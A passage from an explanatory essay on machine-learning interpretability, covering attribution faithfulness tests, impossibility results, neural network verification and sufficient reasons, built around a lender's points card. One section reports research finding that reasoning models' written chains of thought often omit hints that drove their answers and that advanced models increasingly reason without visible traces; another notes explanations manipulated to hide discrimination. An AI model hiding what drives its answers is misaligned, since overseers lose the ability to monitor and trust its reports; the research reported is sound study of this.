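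If the counterfactual really is the closest, the applicant also learns that every smaller change would have left the decision as it was. In practice, as Günther and colleagues point out, software searches for a close input and is not guaranteed to find the closest. Without that guarantee, the applicant learns only the outcome for that one input. If a lender says that an income of $42,000 would have been enough, the applicant can't conclude that $43,000 would be too without knowing that a higher income never counts against an applicant in the model.

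Past cases can serve as explanations too. A loan officer might show the applicant the records of people who gave nearly the same answers, along with their outcomes. Lipton compared this with doctors who cite case studies to support a treatment. If the model itself copies the outcome of the most similar past case, the explanation is exact. For any other model, someone has to decide what counts as similar and which similar cases to show. Of the four possible applicants who differ from the approved one in a single answer, three also get the loan. A lender who showed only those three would leave out the most informative comparison, the applicant who is refused for lack of a steady income.

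*Influence functions*, a related technique, estimate which training records most affected a prediction. A bank could use them to trace a loan refusal to particular borrowers who had defaulted. Chen and Storchan warn that influence functions are fragile for deep networks.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

Researchers judge explanations by several standards. *Faithfulness*, as before, is how closely the explanation matches the model's computation. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Brevity* is how few features get most of the credit. Only faithfulness measures whether the explanation is true. An explanation that gave the applicant's home all the credit for every decision would be perfectly stable and as brief as possible, even if the model ignored the home.

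Selbæk and Hammer found this problem in measures that researchers already use. They damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which measures detected the damage. Two measures of brevity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. Infidelity, a common measure of faithfulness, also failed to detect explanations whose values they had shuffled.

The usual way to check faithfulness is a *deletion test*. The tester removes the features with the most credit and, separately, those with little credit. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change more when the high-credit features are removed. In a variant, the tester removes random groups of features and checks whether the change in output matches each group's total credit.

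Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the tester has to put something in its place, often a grey patch in images or the average value in tables. If six applicants in ten own a home, the average value of "owns a home" is 0.6, which no actual applicant could have. The model then has to handle an input unlike anything in its training data, and its output may change because the input is strange, regardless of how much the missing feature matters. Chen and Storchan similarly argue that tests of faithfulness in general give too much weight to inputs that never occur or could not exist.

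Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids the strange inputs, but it tests a new model rather than the one that made the decision.

Dishonest companies can exploit the same weakness, because methods such as SHAP and LIME also run the model on artificial inputs. Chen and Storchan describe research in which a model's designers changed its behaviour only on inputs that do not occur in practice, and could then produce almost any ranking of features they wanted. Such a model could discriminate against real applicants while its explanations looked harmless.

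Selbæk and Hammer propose a test without deletions. They reason that a true account of what each feature does should be enough to reconstruct the model's outputs. They averaged each feature's contributions across many cases into one curve, added up the curves, and compared the totals with the model's outputs on new data. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the SHAP explanations accounted for about 80% of the variation in the outputs, and the LIME explanations for 54%. LIME's figure rose to 76% when the researchers rescaled its curves, so the curves had much of the right pattern but the wrong sizes. Shuffled explanations did worse than predicting the average output for every case.

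This is good evidence that such explanations carry information about a model. But the test pools many explanations, so the result could be accurate even if the explanation given to one applicant was badly wrong.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, by controlling what a model had learned. In *Feature salience* (2026), they trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs. For one group of models, they put a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. For a second group, they put the watermark on half of the pictures of each animal, so it was no help. A third group saw no watermarks in training.

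The first group of models learned to rely on the watermark. They ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time when the watermark was a clue, but 79% when it was not. A faithful explanation should therefore have assigned the watermark much more importance in these models than in the others.

None of the five attribution methods did this. All five highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the picture, whichever group the model belonged to. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter with no access to the model produced similar pictures.

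Some of this credit may have been deserved. The models that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on pictures that had one, so the watermark probably had some effect on their outputs. Models can also learn to detect a useless watermark in order to ignore it. But an engineer who wants to know whether a model has learned to cheat needs a method that distinguishes the first group of models from the other two, and these methods hardly did. The result also casts doubt on the well-known finding that a classifier of horses relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, and it would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

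The experiment covers one task and one type of network, but there is no agreed test that could overturn its result. Srinivas (2026) writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that thousands of papers have produced neither an accepted definition of feature attribution nor a gold-standard way to evaluate it.

### What attributions cannot show

Some problems would remain even with better tests. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves, such as whether slightly more income would raise an applicant's score.

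The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is *linear* if the contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's contributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

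Suppose a credit score depends only on income, and is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.8 for an applicant. Completeness requires income's contribution to be 0.6. But the score might still be rising at the applicant's income, or it might have peaked at a slightly lower income and now be falling. The contribution is 0.6 in both cases, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would help. The argument is harder with many inputs, but two models can still have identical attributions and respond in opposite ways to small changes in the applicant's inputs.

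The theorem applies only when the inputs vary continuously and the models under consideration can bend freely within a small region, as neural networks can. It doesn't cover the lender's card, because the card's inputs are yes-or-no answers. It also doesn't cover methods whose contributions need not add up to the gap, such as the linear fit to all sixteen applicants, where the contributions total 6/16 and the gap is 7/16. The theorem proves that the inference can fail, but not that it fails for every network people train.

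Agreement between attribution methods is limited evidence that they can predict what a small change would do. The axioms that make attributions similar in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* include completeness and linearity, and two methods could agree closely because they share those axioms, even if both are useless for such predictions.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple remedy: decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether more income would help, a lender can try several slightly higher incomes and look at the scores. This works well for the lender, but the applicant usually has no access to the model.

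Günther and colleagues have tried to work out when attributions can be trusted. They represent what a person already knows about the model as a set of functions that it might be. The prediction rules out the functions that would have given a different output. They call an explanation *informative* if it further restricts how the model could behave on other inputs. If the model might be a decision tree of any depth, even exact SHAP values are uninformative, because a deep enough tree can match the explanation and still give any outputs on a finite sample of other inputs. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help. SHAP values become informative if the person knows that the tree's depth is limited.

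They found the same pattern for counterfactuals that may not be the closest, and for *anchors*, which are rules such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments" that usually lead to the same prediction. A rule without exceptions, by contrast, is informative for trees of any depth. It is close to a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the prediction regardless of the other inputs.

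This standard is strict because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks it unlikely that a bank uses a very irregular tree could reasonably learn something from SHAP values. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, and they leave a probabilistic version of their theory to later work. They advise supplying explanations together with information about how simple or stable the model is, which few recipients get now.

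*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, so complexity is not the only cause of failure. Giving credit to groups of features can succeed where separate scores fail. On the lender's card, this would mean crediting income and the payment record together for an approval that neither could produce alone. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead proposes redefining the scores. Its version avoids all the known cases in which SHAP gives unsatisfactory results, but there may be others that nobody has found yet.

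### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words. Many write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and users can ask for a justification afterwards. This text is easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, and readers may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) study the automatic marking of students' written answers. They require an explanation to reflect the computation that produced the mark. They reject chains of thought as explanations, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that chains of thought often do not reflect that computation.

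In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that drove its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign that the hint had prompted it.

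These figures may not apply to harder tasks. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it cannot easily leave out written steps that it needs to get through a long calculation. This reason for relying on written reasoning is getting weaker as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

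Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the mark with a simple formula instead of leaving the final decision to the language model. Their system first lists up to 15 statements that a student's answer might contain. A language model labels each statement as present, partly present or absent, and the system discards any reasoning the model wrote. The formula then adds up a weight for each label and converts the total into a mark. A teacher who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the mark by hand. Across ten exam questions, the system's agreement with human markers was on average within 0.06 of the best opaque system's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

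The student therefore gets an exact account of how the labels led to the mark. But a language model assigned the labels, and the student has no equally exact account of why it labeled a statement as missing.

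## Formal guarantees about models and explanations

Attributions, counterfactuals and written reasoning usually come with no guarantee that they are true. A proof can provide a guarantee about either the model or an explanation. For example, the regulator can prove that the model never approves anyone who has missed a payment and lacks a steady income. The lender can prove that an explanation is true, such as that an applicant's income and payment record were enough for approval, whatever the other answers were.

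### Proving how a network behaves

The regulator's proof was simple: with neither a steady income nor a clean payment record, nobody scores more than 3 points.

For a neural network, a program called a *verifier* looks for the proof. Somebody gives it the network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, and it tries to establish that

f(x) ∉ U for every x in X.

The verifier disproves the property if it finds an input in X with an unsafe output, and proves the property if it shows that no such input exists.

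One way to do this is exact search. Once the verifier fixes which ReLU units are on (passing their totals along) and which are off, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and linear programming can determine whether any input in X leads to an unsafe output. The verifier goes through the combinations of on and off, dropping groups as soon as they contradict the limits on the inputs. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer. But as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) recounts, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so tools for large networks usually use a method that sometimes fails to reach an answer.

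That method calculates a range for each unit instead of an exact value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a unit computes 2a + 2b + c. If b and c are both 1 and a can be anything from 0 to 1, the total lies between 3 and 5. Each layer's ranges are used to calculate the next layer's, through to the outputs. In the example, one class scores between 15 and 22 and the other between 46 and 55, so the second class scores higher for every permitted value of a.

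The ranges may be too wide, but they always contain every output the network can produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that if the ranges satisfy a property, the true network must satisfy it too. The converse does not hold. Suppose two units both equal x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two ranges as independent can only bound it between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. If it handles x up to 0.5 and x above 0.5 separately, the output range in each case shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

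Splitting a hard case into easier ones is called *branch and bound*. Better verifiers also record how each unit depends on the inputs, which would have solved this example without splitting.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The latest one had 3,373 problems in its main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

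| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one proof covers | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
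| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the 45 that Katz and colleagues worked on. Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished. Three verifiers have now solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The answer to 47 of the problems was a counterexample, so verification also finds faults.

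The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the winner found the transformers much harder. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU units, and the transformer benchmark excluded cases that a simple method could already prove. Difficulty also depends on the set of inputs a proof covers. The safety certificates hold for every state within their limits, but those networks have only two to six inputs. Each proof about VGG-16 covers one picture and slightly altered copies of it, and some allow only a single pixel to change.

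Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a weak test of it. The designers had also removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that answered "proved" every time would have looked perfect. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but training it to be more stable seems to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that, on a standard set of small photographs, a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value classified 84% correctly. One trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range, classified 57% correctly, and the winning verifier could prove that its answer was both correct and stable for only 35% of the photographs.

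Some researchers hope to prove advanced AI systems safe, but current results on language models are much more modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent its input shift slightly. At one size of shift, it certified 54% of 50 samples. A larger safety margin eliminated unsound certificates in the tests but reduced this to 40%. Choosing the margin by testing is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the remaining certificates are sound.

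Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a network that narrowly satisfies a property in theory may violate it when run.

The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce a proof with each positive answer, so that others can check it without trusting the tool. This is becoming more pressing now that verifiers can be written with AI coding assistants. The verifier that came second was written this way over two months, and it had no recorded errors.

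### Sufficient reasons

A verifier can also check an explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a *sufficient reason* for the output f(x) as a set S of features such that

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z.

The left-hand side is the output when the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from z. If S is a sufficient reason, changing the other features cannot change the output. Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and most want it to be *minimal*, meaning that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

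A simple greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the features in S.
2. Pick a feature and ask whether the others in S would still guarantee the output without it.
3. If so, remove it from S. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough. Removing features can only weaken the guarantee, so a feature the algorithm had to keep early on will still be necessary at the end.

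The approved applicant has a steady income, a clean payment record, a home and no savings. If the algorithm tests the home first, it removes it, because the other three facts still guarantee 5 points. It then removes the lack of savings, which also leaves 5. Without the payment record, income alone would guarantee only 3 points, so the algorithm keeps the record, and it keeps income too. If it tests the payment record first, it ends with income and the home instead. These two pairs are the only minimal sufficient reasons for this approval.

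Minimal reasons can differ in length. Consider an applicant who has none of the four things on the card. The lack of a steady income and the missed payment are enough for a refusal. The missed payment, the lack of savings and the lack of a home are also enough, because a steady income alone would bring only 3 points. Both reasons are minimal, so the greedy algorithm may return either the two-fact reason or the three-fact one. Finding the shortest reason is much harder. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that it is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

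They also define a *contrastive reason*, a set of features that could change the output if their values changed. For the approved applicant, one minimal contrastive reason is income, and the other is the payment record together with the home. Each includes a feature from both sufficient reasons, because a sufficient reason left intact would still guarantee approval. If closeness is measured by the number of features changed, the shortest contrastive reason gives the closest counterfactual.

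### Where Shapley values and sufficient reasons disagree

For the same approval, income has the largest Shapley value and belongs to both sufficient reasons, so the two methods agree about it. But the lack of savings has the second-largest absolute value and belongs to neither reason. Anyone who picked the two most important facts by absolute value would choose income and the lack of savings, which together guarantee only 3 points.

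Shapley values can also give positive credit to a fact that had no effect on the decision. Suppose another applicant has no steady income but has a clean payment record, savings and a home. The only minimal sufficient reason for approval is the payment record together with the savings. Owning a home can't affect the decision for anyone without a steady income. The home still has a Shapley value of 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points. This credit comes entirely from the orders in which the home comes first, where learning about it raises the chance of approval from 9/16 to 10/16.

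These cases are not specific to the lender. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Marques-Silva and Huang as evidence that attribution methods can display irrelevant features.

The Shapley calculation is still correct, because to someone who knows nothing else about an applicant, a home is weak evidence in the applicant's favor. But an applicant who asks which facts secured the loan wants to know which facts were sufficient, and the home's Shapley value is misleading for that purpose. A drawback of sufficient reasons is that they don't rank the facts they contain.

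### Finding sufficient reasons in neural networks

For a neural network, each step of the greedy algorithm requires a separate proof, so an image with 1,000 pixels requires 1,000 proofs, many of them hard. Researchers usually make the task easier by letting the pixels outside S change only slightly. This makes the guarantee much weaker than the one for the lender's card, where the other answers could be anything.

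Popular methods that skip the proofs are faster but unreliable. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested two of them on images of handwritten digits, traffic signs and common objects. One was Anchors, the rule-finding method that Günther and colleagues had examined. Its reasons were sufficient in 25% of cases for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for objects.

Their method replaces the network with a much smaller one by merging units that behave alike. The small network gives ranges wide enough to contain the original network's outputs, so a reason sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too crude to determine whether a pixel can be left out of the explanation, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. The method reduced the average time per explanation by 36% to 56%, but one explanation for a traffic sign still took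 almost three hours.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by removing many features at once. Testing each feature separately and then removing all those that passed would be a mistake. The approved applicant would still get the loan if only the clean payment record or only the home were missing, but not if both were missing.

FAME avoids this error by calculating the most harm that each feature could do if it varied, and removing a group only if the combined harm fits within the model's margin. On the lender's card, the applicant has 6 points and can lose 2 without changing the decision. Changing the answer about savings would not lower the score, but changing the home could lower it by 1 point, the payment record by 2 and income by 3. FAME's quick version starts with the least harmful features. It would remove savings and the home, for a total of 1, and stop there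 because the payment record would bring the total to 3. That leaves income and the payment record. In a neural network, FAME can only calculate upper bounds on the harm, so it recalculates them after each round and often finds more features to remove.

On one network for traffic signs, FAME took 7 seconds on average, compared with 185 for the leading earlier method, and its reasons contained 322 features, compared with 338. The earlier method guarantees a minimal reason, which FAME does not do on its own, but a minimal reason need not be the shortest, as in the example of the refused applicant. On another traffic-sign network, FAME was again faster, but its reasons were slightly longer.

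Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network that classifies small photographs, on which the exact method ran out of time or memory. The main stage of FAME took about 32 minutes per image. They report removing an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in one set-up and 241 in another, which left about half of the picture in the explanation in the first case and about three-quarters in the second. The guarantee held only while the pixels outside the explanation changed by less than 1% of their range.

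A sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not a comfortable margin. For the approved applicant, income and the payment record guarantee 5 points, while income and the home guarantee only 4, the minimum for approval. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, add the requirement that the model's confidence stay above a chosen level in every case the reason covers. If the lender required at least 5 points, only the reason with the payment record would qualify.

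They tested the idea on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and convert the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the original case. Requiring a higher guaranteed confidence made the reasons only slightly longer. The guarantee covers only the model's own confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong.

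### What a proof can miss

A proof establishes only what its specification states. The lender's card provably satisfies the regulator's rule about missed payments, but a card that rejected everybody would satisfy it too. The proof also doesn't show whether approved applicants will repay their loans.

The problem is worse for tasks that people can't define precisely. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so researchers usually prove instead that a classifier's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post could pass that test. In the competition's benchmark for object detection, the property holds if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy it while reporting objects that are not there.

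These gaps are a better reason to improve specifications than to give up proofs. Anyone who notices that a specification omits something can ask for another proof, and understanding the model helps people notice. A regulator who has read the lender's two-part rule knows that some people without a steady income get loans and can decide whether to forbid it, while one who has seen only the proof about missed payments may never think to ask about income.

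A proof can also cover the wrong set of inputs. In one of the competition's benchmarks, on robots that recognise objects indoors, the proofs cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, but a real robot's camera moves much further. For the sentence classifiers, software turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof has to cover the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings. The winning verifier found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. The box may also leave out rewordings that nobody thought of.

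Including impossible inputs in the set a proof covers is less serious than leaving out realistic ones. An impossible input can make a true property harder to prove or produce an irrelevant counterexample, but it can't make a successful proof false. Proofs are safer in this respect than deletion tests, where strange inputs can distort the score without anyone noticing. Proof alone can't make up for missing realistic inputs. To include more of them, one benchmark on handwritten digits uses a second network to generate slanted versions of each digit. The proof then covers changes that occur in real handwriting, but only to the extent that the second network imitates them well.

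Finally, a person may learn nothing from a proof. A verifier's proof can consist of thousands of separate cases, and the user sees only a positive answer. This is acceptable if the regulator only wants to know whether the lender obeys a rule, but it is a defect in an explanation. Soria and colleagues argue that pixels are the wrong unit for human readers, and a list of several hundred pixels that determine a label supports their argument.

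Soria and colleagues instead propose reasons made of larger parts. Some image classifiers compare parts of a picture with *prototypes*, typical parts of training images, and explain a decision by showing the prototypes that matched best. In their example, a network identifies a royal penguin because the bird has a royal penguin's beak, with a match score of 8. But a second picture could match the beak just as well and also match two features of the emperor penguin, with scores of 6 and 7. The network would then choose the emperor penguin by 137 points to 115. The same explanation would fit both pictures, so it isn't sufficient to guarantee either decision. Soria and colleagues add more information about matches until the explanation guarantees the decision. Readers will find these parts more familiar, but they still have to judge by eye whether a prototype stands for a beak, because the proof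 does not show that.

Another response is to allow exceptions. Bassan, Huang and Katz describe a common complaint that strict sufficient reasons are too long to be informative, and set out a version that need only hold with a given probability. If the lender's other three facts are equally likely to be true or false, income alone leads to approval in seven cases out of eight. A person who accepts 85% certainty therefore needs to remember only one fact. However, the guarantee now depends on how common each kind of applicant is.

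The greedy algorithm also stops being reliable, because a set of facts can fail the test even though a smaller set inside it passes. For example, the chance of approval is seven-eighths when the set contains only the applicant's income, but adding the applicant's lack of savings lowers it to three-quarters.

There is some evidence that short reasons of this kind help people. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite studies in which such reasons improved people's predictions of a model more than additive attributions did. These studies support the format, a short list of conditions, more than the proof that the conditions are sufficient, because one of the studies introduced Anchors, whose rules are usually not sufficient in the strict sense.

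### Using understanding to shorten a proof

Understanding a model can make a proof about it shorter, as the lender's card shows. A regulator who knew nothing about the points would have to check all four possible applicants with a missed payment and no steady income. A regulator who knew that the points are added together would need to check only the highest total such an applicant could get. If the card had 30 questions, the first method could require hundreds of millions of checks, while the second would still require one sum.

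Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on each network's accuracy over all possible lists. The most direct proof is to run the network on every list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64^4 runs, or about 17 million, and each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

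The researchers had also found that each network does the task by giving most of its attention to the largest number and copying that number to the output. A proof based on this account can cover many lists at once by bounding how badly the attention or the copying could go wrong. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

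Proofs offer a test of mechanistic explanations that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. An explanation of a network that is correct and captures most of what matters should support a short proof of a strong claim, while one that merely sounds right will not.

However, the shorter proofs gave weaker limits than running the network on every list, and the researchers identified an obstacle that worsens with size. Any simple account of a network leaves out small irregularities in its weights. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't examine each one has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. These allowances add up through the network until the proved limit is too weak to be useful.

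*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026) proposes a research programme on this problem that draws on renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while tracking how much the fine detail can matter. An explanation built this way would come with a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out.

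## Whether any of the three properties implies another

Some models have one of the three properties without another. With the lender's card, a reader who understands the whole model can work out the explanations and guarantees from it. If this were true of every model, a regulator could ask for whole-model understanding alone.

| Case | Whole-model understanding | Per-prediction explanation | Formal guarantee |
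|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network for aircraft collision avoidance | No | No | Yes, for each proved property |
| Classifier that copies the most similar of thousands of past cases | Of the rule, but not of its effects | Yes, the case it copied | None without a separate proof |
| Opaque credit model that gives each refused applicant a counterfactual | No | Yes | None, unless someone proves that the counterfactual is the closest |
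| Small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers | Mostly | Yes, in outline | Only a weak one, if it rests on the understanding |

So none of the three properties always implies another. But each implication holds for some models, which raises the question of what conditions each one requires.

### From the whole model to one prediction

A general law implies the narrower laws it covers. In an example from *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), Newton's law of gravity for any two bodies implies a law for the Earth and any other body, but the narrower law does not imply the general one. By the same reasoning, an exact account of how a model treats every input includes how it treats a particular applicant.

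To turn that account into an explanation, a person also has to know the applicant's answers, be able to do the calculation, and produce something that answers the applicant's question. A loan officer who has memorized the card cannot explain a refusal without seeing the applicant's file. In a decision tree 200 levels deep, the calculation can involve up to 200 tests, and a list of them would be accurate but would not help most applicants.

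Understanding a classifier's rule does not guarantee being able to tell which features determined a particular label. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the most similar past cases and copies their majority label. Anyone can understand that rule, and people often call such classifiers "self-interpretable" on the grounds that the neighbours explain the label. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) considers this too simple when each case has hundreds of features, since a person comparing two cases may not see which features made the difference. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 4 because the most similar training image is a 4. A separate calculation found that changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels would change the label to 9, and nobody could have identified those pixels from the rule alone.

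Even with the lender's card, somebody has to choose which of the approved applicant's two sufficient reasons to give as the explanation. Understanding the model provides the facts an explanation can use, but doesn't determine which ones to include.

### From single predictions to the whole model

For the lender, seven explanations are enough to recover every decision. Four sufficient reasons cover the nine approvals: a steady income with any one of the other three facts, or a clean payment record with savings. Three more cover the seven refusals: no steady income and a missed payment, no steady income and no savings, and a missed payment with neither savings nor a home. These seven explanations do not determine the points, because doubling every point value and the threshold would leave the decisions unchanged.

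This works badly for larger models. Suppose a card has 19 questions worth one point each, and the lender approves anyone with at least 10 points. If an applicant has exactly 10 points, it takes all 10 of those answers to guarantee approval, so an applicant who scores on a different 10 questions needs a different explanation. There are 92,378 ways to choose 10 questions out of 19, and just as many minimal reasons for refusal. A person would therefore have to collect 184,756 explanations to cover everybody, even though the rule fits in one sentence.

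Each of those explanations is at least a proof that covers a whole group of cases. SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals establish much less. Günther and colleagues found that no finite number of them is informative if the model can be arbitrarily complex, because changing the model's behavior on a tiny part of the input space is enough to make it fit each explanation.

People often average explanations of single decisions to learn about the whole model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to average the size of each feature's SHAP value over all the data, ignoring its sign, and discard the features with small averages. On the lender's card, the averages are 31 percentage points for income, 19 each for the payment record and savings, and 6 for the home. Someone who ignored the home because its average is small could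 not predict the decision for the few applicants to whom it matters.

Under some conditions, though, a few explanations can reveal the whole model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that report the *gradient*, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation is enough. They proved that a network with one layer of h ReLU units can be reconstructed with a number of queries roughly proportional to h log h, however many inputs it has.

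The gradient of such a network stays constant until some unit switches on or off. Their algorithm moves along a random line through the input space, finds the points where the gradient jumps, and reads a unit's weights from each jump. A second step determines whether those weights are positive or negative, which the jump does not show.

This is compatible with the negative result because Milli and colleagues knew in advance what kind of network they were querying and could choose the inputs. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives similar relationships between the number of counterfactuals someone collects and the accuracy of the copy they can make. A company whose service explains a secret model could therefore leak the model. But the copy is as hard to read as the original, so enough explanations can determine a function without anybody understanding it.

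### Checking explanations from outside

The argument so far has assumed that the explanations are true, but people outside the company may be unable to check this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, considered an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. They define an explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For example, everyone with an income above $40,000 and no missed payments gets the loan.

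The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations are unacceptably inaccurate. To test a rule, the auditor needs other cases from its region, and these may be rare. If a region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs a sample of about a million applicants to expect one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that even an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions needs a sample that grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases in the smallest region. They also gave a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order.

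The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of their examples, all the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear rule that applies inside a ball is used to explain a case on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that is about one case in 69 trillion.

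The example is artificial, and the lower bound is for the worst-case model and explanations for a given auditor. The result also doesn't cover Shapley values, which do not come with a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think an auditor could check rule-based explanations for tables with few features, and an auditor with access to the model might avoid the problem altogether. The result matters most for applicants or campaign groups who pool the explanations they have received. If they cannot tell whether those explanations are true, they have no sound basis for describing the whole model.

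### One set of features for the whole model

It may seem that explaining one prediction must at least be easier than explaining all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that this depends on the kind of model. They extended the idea of a sufficient reason from one input to all of them. A set of features S is a *global sufficient reason* if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for all inputs x and z.

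Anyone who knows an applicant's values for the features in S can then work out the decision without knowing the rest.

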